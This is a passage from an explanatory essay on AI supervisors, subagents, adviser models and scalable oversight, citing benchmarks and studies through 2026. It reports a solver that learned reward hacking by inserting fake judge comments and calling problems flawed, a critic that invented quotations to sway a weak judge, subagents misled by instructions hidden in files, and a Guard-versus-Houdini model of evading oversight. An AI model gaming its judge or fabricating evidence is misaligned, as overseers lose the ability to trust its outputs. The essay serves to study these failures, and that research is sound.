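*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) kept the workers the same and changed only the supervisor. Its test has 258 tasks across 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. Each scenario is a large set of folders containing documents, images, recordings and video, and new files sometimes arrive that change the right answer. The supervisor can read only text, and only in some of the folders. For anything else, it must create a subagent and choose its model, instructions, tools and the files it may open. One model handles text, another also handles images and video, and a third also handles audio. The first two are both Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, and the third is a smaller relative.

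A program checks the result of each task. The overall score multiplies the share of tasks completed by the average of four measures of management:

overall = completed × (tools + read-only + files + medium) / 4

"Tools" is the share of the tools granted to a subagent that it used, and "files" is the same for files. "Read-only" is the share of subagents whose tools respected a restriction to reading: a subagent fails if its job was only to read and the supervisor gave it a tool that can change files. "Medium" measures whether subagents created for images, video or audio did in fact open such files. The top supervisor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored

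0.744 × (0.764 + 0.988 + 0.492 + 0.979) / 4 = 0.744 × 0.806 ≈ 0.600

The table gives the percentages for six of the twelve supervisors.

| Supervisor | Completed | Files | Medium | Average of the four management measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4 | 49.2 | 97.9 | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8 | 45.7 | 96.7 | 77.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6 | 47.5 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 51.0 |
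| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9 | 46.3 | 96.5 | 78.8 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.6 | 37.9 | 95.5 | 77.5 | 43.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5 | 11.7 | 57.2 | 44.3 | 15.3 |

Xiong and colleagues call granting access the main bottleneck in management. By their own formula, however, unfinished tasks lowered Fable 5's overall score more than loose grants of access did. The score would have been 69.4 if Fable 5 had granted exactly the right files, and 80.6 if it had completed every task with the same loose grants. Among the eleven supervisors other than GLM-4.7-Flash, which did far worse than the rest, the average of the four management measures ranges only from about 76% to 81%, while task completion ranges from 56.6% to 74.4%. Most of the difference in their overall scores therefore comes from how many tasks they completed.

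The completion figures are therefore the more informative part of the study. Workers that were mostly copies of Gemma 4 31B completed 146 of the 258 tasks when Gemma 4 31B supervised them, and 192 when Fable 5 did. A better supervisor evidently gets more out of the same workers, even when they are no stronger than the old supervisor.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better supervision. The researchers kept the workers fixed so that the scores would reflect management skill rather than raw ability. But the supervisor has tools for reading, writing and running programs, can do text work itself in the folders open to it, and combines the workers' reports into the final result. A model that does those jobs better will complete more tasks even if it delegates no better. Fable 5's result also includes work by Claude Opus 4.8, which took over the turn whenever Fable 5's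 safety filters declined a request. This happened 124 times, mostly in one scenario on computer security.

Eleven of the twelve supervisors scored at least 92% on choosing the right medium, but the measure is lenient. A text subagent always scores 100%, so a supervisor isn't penalized for failing to create an image or audio subagent when it needs one. It could create only text subagents, answer every question about a photograph from the caption, and still get a perfect score. The supervisors relied heavily on text subagents, and the few image and audio subagents they created nearly always opened the kind of file they were meant for.

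The task results show a mistake that this measure doesn't detect. The researchers placed text files with plausible but wrong information beside some of the images and recordings, and supervisors sometimes used the text without having a worker examine the original. In a scenario about faults in a smart home, one supervisor took a wrong humidity reading from a transcript even though the files flagged the transcript as unreliable. A habit of preferring originals to doubtful copies would have prevented this error, even in a supervisor that couldn't hear.

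A supervisor needs very little knowledge to choose a worker for an image or a recording, since the file extension usually reveals the type. A high score for this choice is no evidence that the supervisor can tell whether the worker's report is true. A supervisor that correctly sends a recording to the audio worker may get back a wrong figure, and it can't listen to the recording to check. The audio worker is the weakest of the three, and during the test's development it sometimes missed an important spoken number. If its report contradicts a written transcript, a supervisor that always believes the same source, whether the worker or the transcript, will sometimes be wrong.

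A supervisor can still test a report on something it can't perceive. It can ask an image worker to copy every number from a photographed table, then check that the rows add up to the printed total. It can compare the time mentioned in a recording with the time in a log. It can also include an image whose contents it already knows, to see how well the worker reads that kind of picture. These checks rely on facts available as text that relate to the picture or recording, so they would do little for a medical scan with no other record of what it shows.

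Asking a second image worker would help less than it seems, because all the image workers in this test are copies of the same model. If one mistakes a smudged 3 for an 8, the others may too, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Xiong and colleagues don't separately measure how well supervisors judge reports. When a final answer is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the worker misread the image, the supervisor accepted a report it should have questioned, or the supervisor misused a correct one. To separate these causes, researchers could give supervisors a mix of true and false reports about images and count how many of each they accept, which would measure a and b in the formula for accepted results.

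### Giving subagents more access than they need

Every supervisor's subagents used less than half of the files it had granted them. Fable 5 came closest to half, at 49.2%, and the figure was at least 36% for each of the eleven stronger supervisors. Excess access is a risk because a subagent can make mistakes or follow instructions hidden in a file or web page, and it can then damage or leak anything it can reach. A subagent that checks trailer regulations needs the product's specifications, for example, but not the company's payroll. Irrelevant files can also use up the limited amount of text that a model can work with. The researchers found that looser grants of access did not raise the share of tasks completed.

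Some excess access is hard to avoid, however. The supervisor must choose the files before the subagent starts, often without having read them. Suppose a subagent must find which of 20 contracts mentions product recalls, finds it in the eighth, and stops. It has used 40% of the files, but the supervisor would have had to know roughly where the answer was to grant fewer. Granting access to exactly the right files takes the same sort of foresight as planning a whole job in advance. Access to unrelated folders is easier to avoid. The scenarios include such folders as decoys, and a supervisor can often rule them out from a general idea of the task. The published precision figures don't distinguish between these two kinds of excess.

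File precision also doesn't detect missing permissions. A supervisor that grants only five of the six files a subagent needs can score 100%, and then the task fails. Subagents' attempts to open files they had no permission to use give some idea of this problem. These attempts averaged 0.48 per subagent under GPT-5.5 and 5.78 under DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two supervisors had almost the same file precision. DeepSeek may have withheld files that its subagents needed, or its briefs may have sent them to files they could not open. In either case, GPT-5.5 matched its instructions to its permissions much better.

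A supervisor that doesn't know which files a job needs could start by sharing a few and add more when the subagent asks. The subagent would then do some of the work of identifying the files, as it finds out what it needs. The supervisor would still have to judge each request, because a subagent misled by a hidden instruction can also ask for the payroll. To judge requests, the supervisor needs only a rough idea of what the task involves. In a job about trailer regulations, for example, it is enough to know that the regulations have nothing to do with salaries.

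### Written knowledge of the workers

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also varied the supervisor while keeping the same six models available as workers. The supervisor had to create subagents, choose a model for each and combine their results. It could not use tools or answer the task itself, and it saw only part of each task, to reduce the influence of its own knowledge. Across eight kinds of task, average scores ranged from 25.15 with the small Qwen3-30B-A3B as supervisor to 50.49 with GPT-5.4. The choice of supervisor could thus double the score even when the supervisor did none of the specialist work. However, the supervisor's general knowledge could still affect the briefs and the final answer.

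Combining results was the weakest of the three skills the researchers examined, behind dividing the task and delegating the parts. A language model graded the skills, and its grades agreed fairly well with a person's (a correlation of about 0.73 for combining results). Xiong and colleagues describe a failure to combine results in a product launch scenario. The supervisor acknowledged a correction in the conversation but never put it into the finished document, so good work by everyone else would have been wasted.

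The most relevant experiment in SwarmBench concerns the supervisor's knowledge of how to allocate work. The supervisor began with a description of each worker based on public information. Gao and colleagues then had a language model study records of earlier runs and write three kinds of notes: general procedures for a type of task, practical tips, and what each worker had done well or badly. With all three, GPT-5.4's average score on four of the tasks rose from 36.4 to 40.4. Removing the notes on the workers lowered the score by 2.49 points, compared with 1.75 for the tips and 1.22 for the procedures.

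The order of the three is uncertain, since repeated runs of other supervisors on single tasks typically varied by about one point. The notes also came from runs on SwarmBench, so some may fit its questions too closely. But the results suggest that a supervisor benefits from knowledge gained through experience with the workers, beyond their published descriptions, and that it can receive this knowledge in writing. On the task of finding the cause of a software failure, GPT-5.4 scored 16.42 with all the notes and 12.55 without those on the workers.

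Notes drawn from GPT-5.4's runs also helped other supervisors, raising the score in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. The notes transferred less well between tasks than between models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to search the web and fill in a large table, notes from the same kind of task raised its score from 19.05 to 23.60, but notes from a task that involved reading many long documents lowered it to 11.42.

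## A weaker worker that consults a stronger adviser

The notes in SwarmBench help a supervisor choose a worker for each part of a job. A company can avoid that choice by giving the whole job to one cheap model and letting it consult a stronger one. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) introduced a tool for this. The worker, which Anthropic calls the executor, runs the task from start to finish. When it can't settle a decision, it consults the stronger model, the adviser, which returns "a plan, a correction, or a stop signal". The adviser has no tools and writes nothing for the user.

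Anthropic describes a weaker model consulting a stronger one as the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which a large model divides the work among smaller ones. The weaker model decides when to ask for advice and whether to follow it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the weaker model has formal authority, but the stronger model has real authority if the weaker one follows all of its advice.

### One consultation

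In an example from Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, a user asks for a "worker pool" in the programming language Go, meaning a program that shares out jobs among several processes running at once. The user also wants the program to shut down without abandoning jobs in progress.

The worker writes that it will consult the adviser and calls the tool without including a question. Anthropic's servers send the adviser the whole transcript: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the list of tools, every earlier result and whatever the worker has written so far. The adviser replies that the tricky part is finishing the jobs in progress, and that the program should stop accepting new jobs and then wait for the remaining ones to finish. The worker reads this and writes the program.

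Because the call is empty, the worker doesn't have to write a brief. Anthropic's early lead agent wrote briefs too vague to be useful, and a weak model might do worse, since it may not understand the problem it is having well enough to describe it. The worker decides only when to call, and in the *Statesman*, Plato's Stranger reserved decisions about timing for the ruler.

An adviser typically generates 1,400 to 1,800 tokens per call, of which 400 to 700 are advice. The rest is reasoning that the worker never receives. In a sample usage record, the worker generates 531 tokens and the adviser generates 1,612, and the adviser's tokens have a higher price. On a job that short, the adviser would probably cost more than the worker. The arrangement saves money on long jobs, where the worker takes dozens of routine steps for each consultation.

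### Scores and costs

Anthropic first tested the tool with Claude Opus 4.6 as the adviser. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about eight more problems per run with the adviser than alone, a gain of 2.7 percentage points averaged over five runs. Each task also cost 11.9% less. However, Sonnet could reason at length before acting only when it worked alone, and it had Anthropic's suggested coding instructions only when it had the adviser. Some of the saving may therefore come from switching off the reasoning, and some of the gain from the instructions.

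The comparison on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, is cleaner because no model used extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model, answered 19.7% of 1,266 questions alone and 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Haiku with an adviser still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but it cost 85% less per task. Each correct answer therefore cost about a fifth as much:

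0.15 / 0.71 ≈ 0.21

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports a later result on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser came within 10% of the score Fable 5 got alone, at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the score at about 92% of Fable 5's and says Sonnet 5 asked for advice roughly once per task. On a different benchmark, BrowseComp, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 orchestrating Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. Because the benchmarks differ, these results don't show which arrangement is better.

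### When the adviser is the smaller model

In its documentation, Anthropic requires the adviser to be "at least as capable as the executor". Claude Code applies the same rule using a ranking of models. Anthropic says that if the chosen adviser ranks below the main model, the program runs the main model without an adviser.

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reversed these roles by training small open models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to advise commercial models whose internal settings they could not change. The small model read a task and wrote advice, the larger model (the "student") did the task with that advice, and a score for the result became the small model's reward. They trained the small model with GRPO, the method also used for the Conductor. For tax returns, the student made a first attempt, the adviser commented on it, and the student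 revised it. For software repair, the adviser gave new advice after every five steps the student took.

Training advisers with the most expensive models as students would have cost thousands of dollars, so Asawa and colleagues trained each adviser with a cheaper student and then paired the adviser with a stronger one. The table shows accuracy for tax returns, similarity to a correct translation for Kalamang (a language with very few speakers), and average number of steps for software repair, where fewer is better.

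| Task | Cheaper student alone | With untrained adviser | With trained adviser | Stronger student alone | With the same trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang translation | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repair | 19.1 steps | 13.7 steps | 14.4 steps | 31.7 steps | 26.3 steps |

The results for advisers that were not trained for the job support Anthropic's rule. Advice from an untrained adviser lowered accuracy on tax returns by 12.8 points. In software repair, such advice saved steps but lowered the share of problems the student solved from 61.2% to 52.6%. An untrained adviser's general ability is the best available guide to whether its advice will help.

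Training removed the harm, and the stronger students also benefited. GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax returns rose by 18.4 points, but the test contained only 25 returns, so the gain amounts to between four and five returns. Gemini 3 Pro solved as many software repair problems as before in 5.4 fewer steps, a reduction of about 17% (5.4 / 31.7). Asawa and colleagues' summary gives this reduction as 24.6%, which is the figure for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.7 / 19.1).

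The experiments on personal preferences show most clearly what a small adviser knew that its student didn't. The student had to write reviews for five named users, each of whom wanted a particular length between 10 and 1,000 words. The task didn't state these lengths, so the student couldn't have worked them out through general ability. The 7B adviser learned them from the rewards and scored 0.94 out of 1. It did better than a prompt that listed every user's preference, apparently because it gave the student only the relevant one, in words that the student would act on. People had told the adviser to consider length. Without that hint, it reached the same score but needed 20 passes through the training data instead of five.

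In software repair, the adviser learned, among other things, to recommend searching the text of files instead of listing folder contents. Its contribution on tax returns is harder to identify. The task already included the complete filing instructions, so the adviser probably learned which steps the student tended to get wrong.

An adviser also helps less when the student already knows the subject. In Kalamang, the trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but GPT-5's by only 1.6. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, training an adviser brought no significant gain. Asawa and colleagues think this is because the adviser had nothing to learn that the student didn't already know.

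Anthropic's rule and these experiments both fit a simpler condition, that the adviser must know something useful that the worker doesn't. A stronger model usually will, and a weaker one can if it has learned from the results of similar work, as the Conductor did. At the trailer company, a weaker adviser might have learned that the owner always wants prices without sales tax.

### What a question costs

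Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why firms might reserve their most knowledgeable people for problems that other workers can't solve. If it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem, it makes sense for production workers to learn to solve the common or easy ones and pass the rest to specialists, who know how to handle exceptions. Nobody has to sort the problems in advance, because workers pass on only those they have failed to solve.

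Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs. A cheap model costs $0.10 per job and can do 80% of them. Each consultation costs $0.30 and always leads to a right result. The strong model costs $0.60 to do a job alone and never fails. If the cheap model asks about exactly the 200 jobs it can't do, the total is

1,000 × $0.10 + 200 × $0.30 = $160

compared with $600 for the strong model. The same sum shows how much a better worker is worth. One that could do 90% of the jobs would need 100 fewer consultations and save $30, so the company should pay no more than an extra $0.03 per job for it. If each consultation cost $3 instead, the better worker would be worth up to $0.30 more per job. The cheaper it is to ask, the less the worker needs to know.

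In the example so far, the worker knows which jobs it can't do. Now suppose it notices only half of them and also asks the adviser about a tenth of the jobs it could have done.

| Arrangement | Consultations | Total cost | Right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker asks exactly when it needs help | 200 | $160 | 1,000 |
| Worker notices half its difficulties | 180 | $154 | 900 |
| Worker always asks | 1,000 | $400 | 1,000 |
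| Strong model does everything | 0 | $600 | 1,000 |

The second worker delivers 100 wrong results, but a manager who looked only at the bill wouldn't notice, because it asks almost as often as the first and costs slightly less. Making it ask every time would prevent all 100 errors for an extra $246, which is worthwhile if a wrong result costs the company more than $2.46.

### When a worker should ask

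Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a junior model should hand a job to a senior one. Let p be the junior's chance of finishing correctly, q the senior's chance, c the cost of handing over and L the cost of a wrong answer. Near the end of the job, finishing alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while handing over costs c + (1 − q)L. The junior should therefore hand over if

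p < q − c / L

With c at $0.30, L at $3 and a senior that is always right, the junior should hand over the task whenever its own chance of being right is below 90%. If the senior is right only 85% of the time, the threshold falls to 75%. To escalate well, a worker must therefore estimate its own chance of success, and it must also know how good the senior is, which is allocation knowledge.

The threshold in this comparison is higher earlier in the job, because the junior would still have to do the remaining steps. But the formula leaves out a benefit of waiting, which is that a few more steps may show whether the junior is on the right track. Shaikh's full solution includes this benefit.

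The formula is easy to apply, but p is hard to estimate accurately. If a worker puts its chance of success at 95% when it is really 60%, it won't ask, and its expected loss in this example is $1.20 instead of $0.30. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra cost that depends on the error in this estimate, and concludes that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule. The worst case is a model that is "confidently wrong". Shaikh also tried the approach on programming tasks with 1.5B and 7B models. At the same cost, handing over partway through an answer did better than deciding after the answer was complete. The test was small, used old models, and applied a constant threshold instead of the full solution.

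### Do models know when they need help?

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight models decide whether to act or pass a decision to a person. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, then chose whether to act on it. In some runs, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, so that the researchers could see how certain each model needed to be before acting.

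The models differed widely in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. In the Qwen family, the larger model was more cautious, escalating half the time at 81%, compared with 56% for the smaller one. Size therefore didn't predict caution, and a company that replaced one model with another from the same family could unintentionally change how often people had to step in.

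To estimate how accurate the models believed they were, the researchers removed the stated accuracy and compared how often each model escalated with and without it. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated itself by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on spotting toxic comments, so the average doesn't help a worker decide about a particular loan.

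Better instructions and training helped some models decide when to escalate. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They also trained the smaller Qwen model on worked examples of how to weigh the risk of a wrong action against escalating. It then decided correctly in almost every case, even on film recommendations, which it had not been trained on. But the prompt gave the model its probability of being right. Without that figure, the model made one up, because it had not learned to estimate its own accuracy, and its score dropped to about 84%.

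Agents may also fail to notice that they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes facts that an agent needs and tests whether it asks a person for them. With complete information, leading models passed 75% to 89% of the tasks. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they passed 4% to 24%. Knowing when to ask evidently doesn't come with skill at the task. The benchmark's score for asking penalises needless questions as well as failures to ask, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training a 32B model on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its results, and the gains carried over to other fields.

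### Deciding for the worker

Anthropic has found similar problems in its own tool, where workers without extra instructions tend to consult the adviser too rarely, particularly in coding. When a Haiku 4.5 worker had not consulted the adviser by its second turn, a short reminder raised its success rate by about seven percentage points. The same reminder did not measurably change Sonnet's success rate and slightly lowered Opus's.

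A reminder can also come too early. On jobs where the worker would normally have waited until at least its seventh turn, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of three to four points. The worker asked before it had read enough to give the adviser useful context, and sometimes the early call replaced a better one later. The simple formula omits this benefit of waiting.

Anthropic's strictest instructions for Haiku require it to consult the adviser before its first change to any file, however small, rather than letting it decide whether it needs help. They describe this as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". Similar instructions raised Haiku's success rate on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about four points. People who knew how coding jobs go wrong had chosen when Haiku should consult, and that timing didn't suit web research.

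A program can also learn when a worker should consult its adviser during a task. *Ask Your Advisor*, a study from October 2026, describes one called ARIA, which does this without retraining either model. *Ask Your Advisor* reports that ARIA recovered 44% to 81% of the difference between the worker's performance and the adviser's across three benchmarks, at less than half the cost of using the adviser alone. If the worker scored 40 and the adviser 60, ARIA would score between about 49 and 56.

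Some of the remaining loss came from workers that received advice but used it poorly. Like Goldman's novice, a worker that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell whether the advice is right. In its suggested instructions, Anthropic tells the worker to give the advice serious weight, but to depart from it if a step fails or a source contradicts it. If the worker's own findings contradict the advice, it should consult the adviser again and describe the conflict. Anthropic also warns that passing the worker's own test doesn't prove the advice wrong, because the test may not check what the adviser was worried about.

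The adviser can judge only what is in the transcript. A cheap model writing the report on Portugal might read in the catalogue that the trailer also carries children but miss what this means for the safety rules. If it consults the adviser for any reason, the adviser can point this out. If the model never opened the catalogue, the adviser has no tool to open it. The adviser could still suggest finding out what the trailer carries, if it knew enough about safety law to ask.

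## Judging work that the judge could not do

Anthropic requires an adviser to be at least as capable as the worker it advises. A supervisor, by contrast, must often accept or reject work by subagents that know more than it does. It may still be able to judge that work, because checking an answer sometimes takes much less skill than finding it.

A judge can check the factors of a number without being able to find them. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order needs 24 divisions to reach 89. Anyone with a calculator can check the answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication. Even the best computers cannot factorise some numbers that are hundreds of digits long, but checking the answer would still take only one multiplication.

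Errors in a research summary can be hard to see from the summary alone. Suppose a subagent reports that sales of bicycle trailers in Portugal grew by 12% a year, citing a trade survey. The survey contains that figure, but for trailers and cargo bikes combined. To catch the error, the judge has to open the survey, find the table and notice that its category is too broad, which is much of the work the subagent did. Even then, a judge that doesn't know how much faster cargo bikes are selling may think the difference is harmless.

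Language models seem to check better than they solve. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five models on programming problems or visual puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but correctly judged whether a proposed answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. The comparison overstates how well the models check, since a checker that accepted every answer from an equally good solver would be right 60% to 74% of the time.

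### Amplification, sandwiching and weak-to-strong training

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, call this problem scalable oversight. They expect that people will one day have to train and supervise systems whose work they can't evaluate, and have proposed several ways to prepare.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that this method combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. For example, the question of whether to sell trailers in Portugal might become questions about prices, rivals and shipping costs, each simple enough for a weak judge. The method depends on the hard question being divisible in this way and on somebody noticing if a question is missing, such as one about safety rules.

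Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal, known as sandwiching, gave researchers a way to study this problem with existing models. People without expertise use a model to try to match the work of experts, and the experts' own judgements show whether they succeeded. Without the experts, nobody could tell whether the non-experts had produced good work or merely felt confident about it. Bowman and colleagues ran question-answering experiments of this kind in 2022.

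In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. The strong model sometimes ends up more accurate than those labels. This could happen if, for example, the weak model labels 1,000 legal memos as good or bad and gets 200 wrong at random. Random mistakes follow no rule, so the strong model may instead learn the rule behind the 800 correct labels. But if the weak model approves every memo that relies on a repealed law, its mistakes follow a rule that the strong model can also learn.

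A weak judge can therefore be a useful teacher if its mistakes have no pattern, but language models often make systematic mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the order of the answers.

### Borrowing expertise through debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Debate might help an orchestrator find gaps in a legal memo, which it could otherwise find only by repeating the subagent's search. If an opposing agent names a missing rule, the orchestrator only has to look it up and decide whether it applies.

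Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. An orchestrator with only one subagent's memo is in much the same position as that judge. When Michael and colleagues tested consultancy with people in 2023, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage of debate in such experiments shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Part of the benefit evidently came from debaters giving the judge missing evidence rather than making the evidence easier to judge.

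Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. This is a weak baseline, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer gives the judge only misleading arguments. Debate also did better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

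Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps. In their setup, one model proposes an answer, a critic running on the same model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it rejects, and the judge sees the whole problem. The table compares this setup with one that has no critic. The gain is in macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

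| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
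| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it benefited as much from a critic as Qwen3.5-35B, which could solve about two-thirds of its programming problems. Execution skill was therefore a poor predictor of which judges a critic would help. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The gpt-oss-20B judge checked much less itself once it had a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. The study had only five pairings, and both conditions held or failed together in each, so their effects can't be separated. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

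In the three pairings where debate worked, the judge scored within three points of the critic, which suggests that it relied on the critic's skill and added little of its own. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers, which lowers b in the formula for accepted results. Letting the two sides reply to each other produced no measurable improvement. On the programming problems, a second consultant defending the answer was no substitute for a critic. A supervisor may therefore get most of the benefit of debate by asking one independent agent to check a result once.

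A supervising agent that relied on a critic would still need to know that the critic was better than itself, which is the difficulty Socrates raises in *Charmides*. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring this before relying on a critic, but this requires problems with known answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Before reading the arguments, judges chose between two statements, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief. The share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that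 could easily be due to chance. Debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but they were still far from expert, since guessing would have scored 50%. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for model judges were inconsistent. When the models were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so there were more correct answers that an argument could overturn than wrong ones it could fix.

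Weak judges may do better when experts try to resolve their differences than when they debate to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge assessed what they agreed on. For the weakest judge, this beat debate by 6.3% on average, but for two stronger judges it did worse by 3.7% and 2.8%, apparently because they could learn something from the conflict. The collaborative approach also won't alert the judge to a mistake that both experts make, because they have no disagreement to resolve.

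### Workers that learn what the judge accepts

In all these experiments, the judge's verdicts had no effect on how the debaters behaved in later tasks. If those verdicts are used as rewards in training, the worker can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a solver from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The solver started slightly below that level but quickly overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

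The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model learns to earn the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The solver learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

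The formula for accepted results treats b, the rate at which a judge accepts wrong results, as fixed. In this experiment the judge never changed, but b rose because the solver learned what the judge would accept. A supervisor that tested its judging skill on last year's subagents could therefore be overconfident with this year's.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic too. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a solver rewarded according to the true answers. The critic therefore closed a little under half of the gap:

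(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is modest. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it won almost every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. With a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in under 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the weaker judge's shortcomings but gave no extra benefit with the stronger judge.

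In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the weaker judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A subagent can therefore recognize that another subagent's work is wrong and still fail to convince a supervisor that doesn't understand the objection.

An orchestrator that commissions a single report doesn't train its subagents, but their developers already have. For work that a program can't check, such as creative writing or experiment design, developers rely heavily on ratings by experts and language models, according to Elasky and colleagues. A legal subagent may therefore have had plenty of practice writing memos that raters like.

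### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. They treated it as a contest between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. They rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, on which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

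p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the ratings are equal, p is 50%. A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

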